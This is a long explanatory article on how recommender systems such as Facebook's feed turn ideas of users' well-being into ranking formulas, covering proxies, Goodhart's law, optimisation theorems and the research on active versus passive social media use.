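# When systems built to benefit their users misjudge what is good for them

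## How a platform decides what is good for its users

Recommender systems select and order what each person sees on a social network, video site or news app. Most favour items a user is likely to click, watch or comment on. Some companies have also tried to make theirs serve users' well-being, and makers of chat assistants attempt something similar when they train on users' ratings. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, pledged to make time on Facebook "time well spent". He wrote that month that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions". According to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018), he expected people to spend less time on the site in the short term, but thought the change would be better for users and the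 business in the long term.

The phrase "time well spent" came from a campaign against companies like Zuckerberg's. In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a design ethicist at Google, wrote a presentation on how small design choices, such as push notifications and endlessly scrolling pages, become large distractions when billions of people encounter them. It spread quickly inside Google, and Harris built on its success to launch a movement called Time Well Spent. He may not have coined the name, since *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)*, an open letter to Zuckerberg, says its unnamed writer did so in a conversation with Harris. Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* called Zuckerberg's wording a clear reference to Harris's work. Harris was unimpressed, arguing that as long as Facebook depended on advertising, it would have a reason to maximise the time people spent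 there.

One common view of attempts like Facebook's to steer people for their own good is that well-meant steering towards a wrong objective fails without anyone noticing. This view combines three claims: that the steering was well meant, that the company's idea of its users' good was wrong, and that nobody noticed the failure. Any of them could be true while the others are false. Checking them against the record requires some knowledge of how a company turns an idea of what is good for people into the order of posts on a screen.

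### How ranking works

Ranking means ordering the items a user could see by a computed score. Facebook (2021) explained its ranking with a hypothetical user, Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run, another friend has posted a photo of his dog, a Page Juan follows has linked to an article about viewing the Milky Way, and a cooking group has added four sourdough recipes.

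The system first gathers as candidates the posts that Juan's friends, groups and Pages have shared with him since his last visit, older posts he never saw, and posts he did see that have since started a conversation among his friends. Facebook said the average user had more than 1,000 candidates per day. A fast, rough model narrows these to about 500.

Neural networks then estimate how likely Juan is to take each of several actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, commenting on it or sharing it. The estimates draw on signals such as the type of post, its age and Juan's history with its author. If he often shares what Saanvi posts and her video is only a few hours old, the predicted chance that he will like it goes up.

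A formula combines the predictions into one number:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. The system sorts the posts by V, then breaks up runs of similar items, such as several videos in a row.

The weights can change which post ranks first. Suppose Juan has a 20% chance of liking Saanvi's video and a 1% chance of sharing it, while for the Milky Way article the chances are 10% and 5%. If a like and a share both have a weight of 1, the video scores 0.21 and the article 0.15, so the video ranks first. If a share has a weight of 4 instead, the video scores 0.24 and the article 0.30, so the article ranks first. The order changes because someone has judged a share to be worth more, while the predictions about Juan stay the same.

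*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes much the same sequence at other large platforms. The real formulas are far longer than Juan's. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists over 100 prediction models for the Facebook feed and concedes that no single prediction perfectly measures whether a post is valuable to someone. Outsiders can rarely see the weights. When X published its feed's code, PPC Land reported, the documentation showed which predicted actions count for a post and which count against it, but not how much each one counts.

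The people who build these systems sort their measurements into a few types. Engagement is a user's recorded action on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share, or time spent watching. Retention is whether users keep coming back, which companies often measure by daily active users. A quality score rates the item itself, regardless of who is looking at it, for example for spam or for how informative an article is. An item-level survey asks a user about one item, such as whether a post was worth their time, and a user-level survey asks about their overall experience or state of mind.

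Platforms rank mostly by engagement because behavioural data is plentiful and ranking by it keeps people using the platform. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In experiments in 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order. Over the next three months, those users spent on average 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of ranking by engagement, since the normal feeds also used many other factors, but the platforms at the workshop reported the same pattern from experiments lasting years.

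### Four levels of objective

"Facebook maximises engagement" can mean several things, because a company can pursue a quantity at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels, two of which rely on experiments. In an A/B test, the company gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. A holdout is a random group that stays on the old version, often for months, so the company can measure a change's longer-term effect.

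| Level | How the company uses the quantity | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Managers set it as a target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | Teams answer for its movement over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout | Change in daily active users, in posts viewed, in quality |
| Launch test | Teams run an A/B test for a week or two and decide whether to release a feature | Change in clicks, in posts viewed, in quality |
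| Ranking formula | Software computes it for every candidate item | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

Zuckerberg's announcement changed the company's goal but left open how the software should score each post, which it has to do within a moment of Juan opening the app. Nobody can observe how much one dog photo added to a person's life, so a company that adopts well-being as its goal has to base the scores on something else it can measure.

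The levels can also give different results for the same change. When Facebook tried a semi-chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. In the 2020 test described above, it fell by 20% over three months. These were separate experiments with different designs, so length alone may not explain the gap. Still, a team that looked only at the first ten days would have badly underestimated the change's effect. Effects on well-being may well appear more slowly than effects on time spent, in which case a launch test would be even more likely to miss them.

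### The welfare model

A welfare model is the set of assumptions, stated or built in, by which a system decides what is good for its users. It has four parts, each linked to the next: a view of the good, an indicator (an observable circumstance that is supposed to go with the good), a signal (what the platform can record), and a weight.

Facebook's 2018 change shows all four. Zuckerberg wanted the service to be good for people's well-being, which in his account meant more contact with other people and less passive watching and reading. The indicator was conversation between people who know each other. For a signal, the company said it would predict which posts a person might want to interact with friends about, and it singled out posts that start back-and-forth discussion in the comments. Its announcement is quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers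 & Brands In News Feed* (2018). The weights came from a points system for what Facebook called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. In the resulting formula, "likely to get comments" stands in for "good for people's well-being". Each step toward that formula is a plausible assumption that might not hold.

The quantity recorded at the end of such a chain is a welfare proxy, a measurable stand-in for users' good. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls MSI an explicit proxy for well-being. Proxies are normal, since hardly any measurement captures everything people mean by a value. Well-being is harder to capture than most values because researchers do not agree on how to define it.

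A company might give comments a high weight in its formula because it believes that conversation is good for people, or because people who get comments come back more often. The formula would be the same in either case. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues add that even a system's designers often cannot tell what values its metrics represent. A formula by itself is therefore poor evidence of a company's motives. Anyone who wants to know whether a weight was meant to benefit users has to look at the discussions and documents around it.

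### Three views of a person's good

Deciding what is good for users starts with the philosophical question of what well-being consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines well-being as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful as a means to something else. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

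Hedonist theories hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one, judged by how pleasant their experiences are. A platform that took this view would look for signs of enjoyment. It might count laughing reactions or ask people about their mood while they use the app.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want, so even something excellent adds nothing to their well-being if they don't want it. Engagement fits the simplest version of this view, which treats each click as a choice that reveals a preference. But people click out of habit, without knowing what they will get, or because nothing better is on offer. Some philosophers therefore count only "ideal" preferences, roughly those a person would have if they were well informed and thinking clearly. A platform cannot record these directly, so the closest it can get is to ask people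 afterwards for their considered opinion.

Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge or health, are good for people in themselves, whether or not people want them. Quality scores suit this view because they rate an item regardless of the viewer's tastes. A measure of contact between friends suits it too, if friendship is on the list. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the problem of who should write the list, and whether it is permissible to set aside a person's preferences as misguided when they conflict with it.

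Ana, an invented user, opens a video app at eleven in the evening and watches comedy clips until two. She enjoys them, but the next day she is tired, does her work badly and wishes she had gone to bed instead. Was the evening good for her?

A hedonist has to weigh Ana's three hours of laughter against the miserable day that followed, and either could outweigh the other. The app's signals cover only the night. She laughed at the clips and watched them to the end, but the app has no record of her next morning. A company could therefore have a sound view of what is good for her and still misjudge the night, because it stops measuring when she closes the app.

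The desire theorist's problem is that Ana wanted two incompatible things at different times. At one in the morning she wanted another clip, and at nine she wanted to have slept. Ranking by watch time favours the first desire, while a survey the next day would capture the second. Several platforms now predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking. Stray and colleagues cite converging arguments from philosophy, bioethics and AI research that informed and deliberate judgements, perhaps made in retrospect, are better than immediate ones. They also suggest showing people a summary of their past month on a platform and asking how well it matches their goals, a method some in the industry call "the regret test". But Ana's judgement in the morning is biased too, because she now feels the tiredness and no longer feels the fun. She may also think that a serious person ought to regret comedy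 clips. Her regret is better evidence of what is good for her than her watch time is, but it isn't conclusive.

On an objective list view, whether the night was good for Ana depends on what is on the list. If health is on it and amusement is not, the night was bad for her. If she spent those hours swapping clips with an old friend, friendship may count for more than sleep. A platform that rewards comments between friends would record only the benefit in that case, because it measures her messages but not her sleep.

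Judging a real system does not always require choosing among the three views. A feed that makes its users miserable, shows them what they have said they do not want and leaves them misinformed fails on all three. The hard cases are more like Ana's, where the views conflict, or where the answer under a single view depends on when someone asks.

### Steering, paternalism and manipulation

Fortune (2018) described Harris's old job at Google as working out how to "ethically steer and manipulate the human mind". Steering and manipulating are different. Steering is arranging what people see or are told to change what they do, think or feel, and benevolent steering aims at the good of the person steered. Paternalism is narrower. In Gerald Dworkin's analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party acts paternalistically towards another when it interferes with their liberty or autonomy,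 without their consent, and only because it believes this will make them better off. Manipulation is defined by its means. It influences a person by getting around their judgement instead of informing it.

Suppose the video company decides that Ana should sleep more. If it put a clip about the effects of lost sleep at the top of her feed at midnight and changed nothing else, that would be steering and arguably nothing more, since she can scroll past it. Locking her out at midnight without asking her would be paternalism but not manipulation, because she can see what the company has done and object to it. Falsely telling her that there are no new clips tonight would be manipulation, and also paternalism, because the company would be lying for her benefit without her agreement. The same lie told to push her towards a paid subscription would be manipulation but not paternalism. If Ana had asked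 for the midnight lock herself, it would be neither paternalistic nor manipulative.

Ranking for users' well-being is harder to classify. Suppose the company lowers the weight on comedy after midnight and tells nobody. Ana can still search for the clips, so it is debatable whether the company has interfered with her liberty. But she did not agree to the change, and she cannot object to it without knowing about it. John Stuart Mill argued that when society interferes with an adult's choices for that person's own good, it usually misjudges the person. How far his argument applies to a quiet change of weights depends partly on whether the change counts as interference.

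## The ways a model of users' good can be wrong

A welfare model is misspecified when it differs from users' actual good in ways that affect what the system does. Not every difference has an effect. If Facebook doubled every weight in its formula, every score would double and Juan would see the same posts in the same order. Let G be the true value to a user of seeing an item, and M the score the system gives it. The model is misspecified if sorting by M systematically puts different items at the top than sorting by G would. Anyone who claims that a model is misspecified has to say what G is, and the answer differs between hedonist, desire and objective list theories.

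Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the objective a designer writes down with what the designer, the user and others affected by the system value. They think gaps between the two are often unavoidable, and liken the problem to writing a contract that covers every circumstance. If they are right, nearly every welfare model is misspecified to some degree, and we learn little from finding a flaw in one. The kind of flaw and how much it harms people matter more.

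### Five errors

A model of users' good can be wrong in how it defines that good, in the indicators and signals it uses as proxies for it, or in the weights it assigns. It can also leave something out, or become inaccurate once a company acts on it.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| A false theory of what helps people | A company believes people are better off the more news they read, when heavy reading mostly makes them anxious |
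| A poor indicator of a sound theory | A company rightly believes friendship is good for people and counts comments between friends, many of which are arguments |
| Wrong weights | A company gives a share four times the weight of a like, when the two do a user equal good |
| People or effects left out | A navigation app saves drivers time by sending them down a quiet street, and ignores the people who live there |
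| A relation that breaks under optimisation | Posts with many comments used to be the interesting ones, until authors learned to end every post with a question |

These errors need different repairs. Better measurement doesn't correct a false theory. The company in the first example could record reading time perfectly and still make its users anxious. A company can replace a poor indicator, but the replacement may be poor too. Early recommender systems often ranked by clicks, which rewarded catchy titles over good content. Stray and colleagues warned in *What are you optimizing for?* that moving from clicks to time spent in an app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction, which is harder to measure.

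Researchers also use convenient indicators. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), a mathematical model of creators competing for recommendations, uses engagement as its proxy for user welfare and assumes that a user's benefit equals the quality of the content they consume. Such a model can show how competition changes the quality of content, but not whether engagement is a poor indicator of welfare, because it already treats engagement as a measure of welfare.

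Weights are hard to set even when a company can measure the goal. Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise long-term retention. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations. Data on ordinary use is more plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways the company cannot see, and those differences bias the estimates. Choosing weights to maximise well-being involves the same difficulties, and the company also has no agreed measure of success.

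A model of users' good can leave out people or effects. The navigation example comes from Stray and colleagues, who use it to show that recommendations affect non-users. Models also commonly leave out public debate. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray and colleagues point out that society may suffer if a system attends only to individuals' well-being. For example, a feed could please all its users and still leave the public badly informed.

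A system can also fail people even when it has their data. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a system that learns from everyone's honest ratings but allows some error in fitting them. If people's tastes meet certain conditions, the system recommends one of their favourites to each majority user but gives minority users something popular instead of what they like best.

A model of users' good can leave out a cost. For example, an app may recommend a popular restaurant across town without accounting for whether the meal is worth the drive. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) addresses this problem by defining a user's welfare as the benefit of an outing minus the cost of getting there. It proposes two rules for when the app should recommend an option: one requires the chance that the user will be better off to exceed a threshold,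 and the other requires the expected loss compared with the user's best alternative to stay below a limit. If no option passes, the app can leave the choice to the user. Uğurel and Yabe have tested these rules only on simulated travellers.

### Goodhart's law

The last error in the table is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In 1975 he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. A later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that people tend to run together under this name:

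- Regressional: choosing items with high scores also chooses items whose scores are too high by luck.
- Extremal: pushing a proxy to extreme values leads into conditions where nobody has checked how it relates to the goal.
- Causal: acting on the proxy changes or bypasses whatever linked it to the goal.
- Adversarial: other people with aims of their own exploit the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of systems trained against a learned score, gives a hypothetical example of the causal kind. Suppose longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A system that selects for length will then produce longer answers that are no better.

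Creators can make a signal of quality unreliable without meaning any harm. An author who ends a recipe with "What do you put in yours?" may just like hearing from readers, but once every author does it, a long comment thread no longer indicates that a recipe is interesting. Publishers also adapted to Facebook's meaningful social interactions (MSI) score.

*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) uses film and video ratings to simulate a platform with a setting, λ, that trades bias against variance in its predictions. In one set of simulations, users did best with λ at 0.8 when creators did not respond to the recommendations, but with λ between 0.2 and 0.4 when they did. A company that tuned λ on past data alone would have set it too high.

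### What misspecification is not

A company that deliberately exploits its users can end up with the same formula as one that misjudges what is good for them. The exploitative company knows that a signal is associated with harm and keeps rewarding it for its own benefit, so its model of users' good may be quite accurate. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. A company that knows this knows that engagement with such content is a poor indicator of users' good, so a mistaken model would not explain why it kept rewarding that engagement.

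Gaming by outsiders is different from misspecification, which is a flaw in the welfare model behind a formula. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for identities such as Christian or African American. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. The two problems can overlap. If a formula worked well until outsiders learned to exploit it, it becomes misspecified when the company leaves it unchanged. If the company could have predicted the gaming, it made a mistake from the start.

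Random measurement error does not consistently push estimates up or down. Juan might accidentally like a post he meant to scroll past, or enjoy one and forget to like it. Over many users and posts, these errors cancel out in the average, while a misspecified model stays wrong however much data the company collects. Random errors still affect rankings, because the system shows people the posts with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high partly by chance.

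### What a weak proxy gains

Suppose that, across all the items a platform could show, the proxy M and the true value G are jointly normal with correlation r. Each then follows a bell curve, and r measures how closely the two go together. If both are in standard deviations (SD) from their averages, then

G = rM + √(1 − r²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of M. Z averages zero whatever the value of M, so an item that scores m on the proxy has an expected true value of rm.

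If the platform picks the top 1% of items by proxy score, it picks every item more than 2.326 SD above average. The average score of the chosen items is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by the share chosen, or 0.0267 / 0.01 = 2.67 SD. Their expected true value is therefore 2.67r SD above average, where r is the correlation between proxy score and true value.

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues' workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated about 0.2 with the actual answers. If the survey answer is the true value, picking the top 1% by prediction gains 0.53 standard deviations (2.67 × 0.2), compared with 2.67 if the predictions were perfect.

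But a survey answer is only a stand-in for well-being. Suppose it correlates 0.3 (an invented figure) with an item's effect on well-being, and the prediction holds no information about well-being beyond what the survey answer provides. The prediction's correlation with the effect on well-being is then the product of the two correlations, 0.06, and the gain in well-being is 0.16 SD. The table shows the effect of selecting more or less strictly.

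| Share of items chosen | Gain on the proxy (SD) | Gain on the survey answer (SD) | Gain in well-being (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

A weak proxy still helps in this model, and stricter selection helps a little more. The danger is that a company will be overconfident about how much it has helped. If it took the 2.67 SD rise in its proxy for the rise in its users' well-being, it would overstate the benefit by a factor of about seventeen.

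Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar result for a proxy equal to the goal plus a discrepancy, even when the discrepancy depends on the goal. If the goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more, stricter selection on the proxy keeps raising the expected goal. But among the items that pass, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks towards zero, so the proxy becomes nearly useless for choosing among them. They call this outcome "benign".

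Much of this reassurance comes from assuming that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also studied errors that follow a power law, under which huge errors are far more common. In one case, where the goal ranged from 0 to 1, stricter selection first raised the goal's expected value and then lowered it, eventually back to its level with no selection. Their rough rule from such cases is that when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% can be counterproductive.

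El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have already seen. The measure of the user's satisfaction underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure still had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction, four times the figure from Cunningham and colleagues' workshop. But the version with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose the size of the drift and of the error, and they do not regard the simulation as compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that even when a measure correlates highly with true satisfaction across all versions, the version that scores highest on it can be far from the best.

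### When a gain turns into a loss

Even a proxy that a company measures without any error can do harm if it omits something that competes with it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this. It rests on the following assumptions:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and their utility U is continuous and rises with each attribute.
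- The attributes compete for limited resources. A continuous function C, which also rises with each attribute, has to stay at or below zero.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The system's proxy is continuous and rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L. It ignores the others.
- The system moves step by step through possible states of the world, and in the long run it pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

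The theorem also needs a condition on U and C together. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If this condition holds, maximising any such proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, however low u is, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the system can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

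The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least u. From there, the system can still lower an attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Every state with a higher proxy value has utility below u, so a system that keeps raising the proxy ends up in one of those states.

An invented example with two attributes shows the process. Ana's app affects how much conversation she has, c, and how rested she is, r. Her utility is c + r, but the app's proxy for it is c alone. Conversation cannot fall below zero, and each further unit reduces the rest she can get by more than the last, so r can be at most 10 − c²/8.

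| Conversation (the proxy) | Rest | Ana's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 12 | −8 | 4 |
| 16 | −22 | −6 |

Up to c = 4, an extra unit of conversation takes away less than one unit of Ana's rest, so she gains. Beyond that point it takes away more than one, and by c = 8 she is only as well off as she was at the start. The proxy rises throughout. The example involves no noise, gaming or false belief about conversation, which is good for Ana at every point in the table.

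Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the recommender optimized a proxy that included only revenue and quality of engagement, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. Every other pair of attributes also led to a loss of utility in the end.

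The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Ana's rest could not fall below 8, the app would have to stop at c = 4, which is the best outcome for her. If each unit of conversation always reduced her rest by half a unit, her utility would be 10 + c/2 and would keep rising, because the compactness condition would fail. Omitting an attribute that does not compete with the proxy also causes no loss.

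Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine ways to prevent the loss. One is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. This is safe but may achieve little. With Ana's rest fixed at 10, for example, the app could not add any conversation.

Another is to let people change the proxy or switch the system off at regular intervals. This alone can't guarantee that they avoid a loss unless they switch the system off at once, because a badly behaved system could destroy a great deal of rest for a tiny gain in conversation before anyone stepped in. But if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, they can keep choosing a proxy made up of the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. Each round then brings an improvement. For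 Ana, that would mean rewarding conversation up to c = 4 and stopping there. In the model, combining regular updates with holding the omitted attributes fixed leads to the best possible state.

Real platforms meet some of these conditions. They change their formulas often, and none pushes a single fixed proxy to its limit, so the theorem identifies a danger but doesn't predict how close any company will come to it. The harder condition to meet is knowing when to change the proxy. To stop at c = 4, the app's makers would have to know how much rest Ana was losing and how much it mattered to her. If they could measure that, they could have included it in the proxy from the start.

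## The theory that active use helps people and passive use harms them

In December 2017, a month before Zuckerberg announced the new goal, Facebook published the research that it said informed its work on well-being. In the statement, *Hard Questions*, Facebook's director of research, David Ginsberg, and a social psychologist on its staff, Moira Burke, argued that social media's effect on people depends on how they use it. They wrote that passive use, meaning scrolling and reading without interacting, tends to make people feel worse, while active use, such as exchanging messages and comments with friends, tends to make them feel better. They said the causes of the harm were unclear, but mentioned two hypotheses, that people compare themselves with the flattering picture others give of their lives, or that time online replaces time with others in person.

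Ginsberg and Burke also made a narrower claim in the statement. They wrote that posting status updates to everyone "wasn't enough", because people had to interact one-on-one, and that the benefits were greater with close friends. A status update is active use, so the broad theory predicts that posting one helps. The close-friends theory predicts little benefit, so evidence for one theory may not support the other.

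### The studies Facebook cited

Of the studies that Ginsberg and Burke used to contrast active with passive use, the University of Michigan's *Passive Facebook usage undermines affective well-being* (2015) was best able to show causation. In a laboratory, Ethan Kross and Philippe Verduyn randomly assigned students to spend ten minutes either reading Facebook or posting and talking to friends there. The readers were in a worse mood at the end of the day. The university's *Passive Facebook use undermines how a person feels* noted that running the experiment in a laboratory let the researchers infer cause and effect. Kross and Verduyn then surveyed people repeatedly in daily life, found the same decline after passive use, and traced it to envy.

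The students were randomly assigned to read or write, so their earlier moods are unlikely to explain the gap. But the experiment covered only ten minutes of one day. And because it compared reading with writing, it cannot show whether writing on Facebook is better for people than staying off it.

The second study, from the University of California San Diego and Yale, was *Association of Facebook Use With Compromised Well-Being* (Shakya and Christakis, 2017). It matched answers to a national survey with respondents' Facebook records from 2013 to 2015. Using 1,398 pairs of surveys taken a year apart, it tested whether Facebook use in one year predicted mental health in the next, after allowing for mental health in the first. People one SD above average in clicking links, or roughly four times the average number of clicks, later rated their mental health 0.08 SD lower, about 0.06 points on a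 scale from 1 to 4. The difference for liking other people's posts was 0.07 SD.

The association for status updates was 0.05 SD, also in the harmful direction. Ginsberg and Burke reported the results for links and likes but left out this result, which counts against the broad theory. Shakya and Christakis thought the pattern reflected the quantity of use rather than its kind. They could not test the close-friends theory because they had no counts of comments or messages. They also could not establish causation, since someone whose life got worse during the year may have turned to Facebook as a result.

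According to Pinker's *Does Facebook Make Us Unhappy and Unhealthy?*, Facebook responded to this study by citing earlier work by Burke and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University. That work is also the main support for the close-friends theory. Burke and Kraut recruited 1,910 users in 91 countries through Facebook advertisements, surveyed them monthly for three months and matched their answers to logs of their activity (Spice, 2016, *Friends Help Friends on Facebook Feel Better*).

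In their summary of *Online or offline* (2016), Burke and Kraut reported that people who received about 50 more comments than average from close friends improved by 1–3% on life satisfaction, positive mood, social support and loneliness. Their stress, depression and negative mood did not change. Comments from acquaintances were associated with gains of 0.5–1.5%. Reading about acquaintances without talking to them was associated with a rise of about 1% in negative mood and no change in the other measures. Carnegie Mellon's announcement compared the benefit of close friends' comments to that of getting married or having a baby. The comparison sounds more impressive than the percentages because well-being scores change little from month to month, even after large events.

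Burke and Kraut controlled for each person's well-being in the previous month, which makes it less likely that their result is explained by happier people attracting more comments. But they did not assign comments at random, so the same data could arise if, for example, a good holiday lifted Juan's mood and also prompted his friends to comment on the photos. They also counted the comments without analysing the text, so they could not tell whether kind and hostile comments have the same effect.

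Ginsberg and Burke cited another experiment, from Cornell, that doesn't fit the broad theory well. Stressed students were randomly assigned to scroll through either their own Facebook profile or a stranger's for five minutes. Both groups were only reading, but those who looked at their own profile felt more self-affirmation. Burke and Kraut had listed other exceptions in 2016. Talking with close friends reduced stress for most people but increased it for those who had recently lost a job. People who were uncomfortable talking face to face felt more connected the more they read.

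### Later tests

Later researchers did not agree on how to measure the two kinds of use. *The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (2022), a review of 40 survey studies, counted 36 ways of measuring them. The studies yielded 172 associations between active or passive use and well-being or distress, and most studies did not support the predicted pattern. The review suggests that time spent on active and passive use may be too coarse a measure because it ignores the content, who sends it and who receives it.

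Rebecca Godard and a colleague, Holtzman, combined 141 studies of about 145,000 people in *Are active and passive social media use related to mental health*. Most of the 897 correlations they collected were below 0.10 in size, which means that the type of use accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people on those measures. The exceptions fit the broad theory only in part:

| Type of use | Measure | Correlation |
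|---|---|---|
| Active | Online social support | 0.34 |
| Active | Well-being | 0.15 |
| Active | Positive mood | 0.11 |
| Active | Symptoms of anxiety | 0.12 |
| Passive | Online social support | 0.15 |

Users who were more active reported higher well-being but also more anxiety. Passive use had only one sizeable correlation, which was with a benefit. It was associated with worse emotional outcomes on social media in general, but not in social media groups.

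Averages this small can hide large differences between people. For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) asked 63 Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week how happy they felt and what they had been doing online. They used the 2,155 responses to estimate the association between social media use and happiness separately for each teenager. After passive use, 46% felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. These were mostly happy teenagers from one school, and the researchers could not rule out that mood affected use. Even so, a feed that discouraged passive use for all of them might have left more of them worse off than better off.

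The study also shows that the two kinds of use are hard to separate. Beyens and colleagues counted sending a WhatsApp message as active use and reading one as passive use, so a conversation with a close friend counts as about half passive. The teenagers felt better when they had spent more time reading WhatsApp messages.

*A meta-analysis and intensive longitudinal investigation*, Godard's 2025 thesis, found that active use was more positively associated with well-being among adolescents than among adults, and passive use more negatively. Godard also surveyed 495 young adults 21 times over a week. Active use predicted feeling more connected later, and passive use predicted feeling less connected. People who felt more connected were in a better mood. All of these associations varied significantly from person to person.

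Recent experiments have not settled the question. *Logging Out or Leaning In?* (2025), a trial with 393 young Canadians, comes closest. It recruited people with elevated symptoms who thought social media was hurting them, and randomly assigned them to coaching in better use, abstinence or a control group. Both coaching and abstinence brought benefits, especially for anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to UBC Psychology's *How to reduce social media stress by leaning in*. The coaching encouraged people to talk with friends through comments and direct messages instead of scrolling, much as the theory recommends. But it also encouraged them to mute or unfollow accounts that made them envious, so the trial cannot show which part of the advice helped. Simply Psychology's *Logging Out Or Leaning In?* reports that the abstinence group cut its active use as well as its passive use and still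 benefited, so any benefit these people lost by cutting active use was smaller than what they gained from giving up the rest.

Two newer studies challenge the close-friends theory. Qiao and Ji (2026), in *The Differential Effects of Public and Private Active Social Media Use*, surveyed 689 Chinese adolescents and then ran a scenario-based experiment with 158 participants. In both, posting publicly had a stronger effect on well-being than private one-to-one messaging. This is the reverse of what Ginsberg and Burke reported about broadcasting, though a single survey and a set of scenarios are weaker evidence than months of real activity would be.

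Some researchers still treat the broad theory as established. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* describes an experiment designed mainly to reduce passive use and leave active use alone, on the grounds that active use improves well-being.

### What people call a meaningful interaction

Burke and Kraut, with Litt and Zhao, later studied "meaningful social interactions", the phrase that Zuckerberg had made into a company goal. For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today's Media Landscape?*, they asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent social interaction and rate how meaningful it was. People called an interaction meaningful if it had an emotional, informational or practical impact that they believed improved their own life, the other person's life or the relationship. The same features made a high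 rating more likely in all three countries, and a platform can detect some of them from comments.

| What went with a meaningful interaction | What comments can reveal about it |
|---|---|
| An impact that improves a life or a relationship | Very little: a reply shows that someone responded, not that it helped |
| A close tie, such as family or a friend | Whether the two are connected on the platform and how often they interact there |
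| A community tie, such as a neighbour | Perhaps membership of the same local group |
| A shared activity | Little, unless someone mentions it |
| Contact in real time | How quickly the replies follow one another |
| Planning beforehand, and photos or videos | Some traces, if people plan or post on the platform |

A count of comments alone records none of this. A platform that also looks at who is commenting, and how fast, can better detect the conditions that make an interaction meaningful, but it still doesn't measure the impact. Suppose Juan and his cousin exchange forty comments in ten minutes about an election. Because they are family talking in real time, the exchange looks meaningful in the data, even if they don't speak for a month afterwards.

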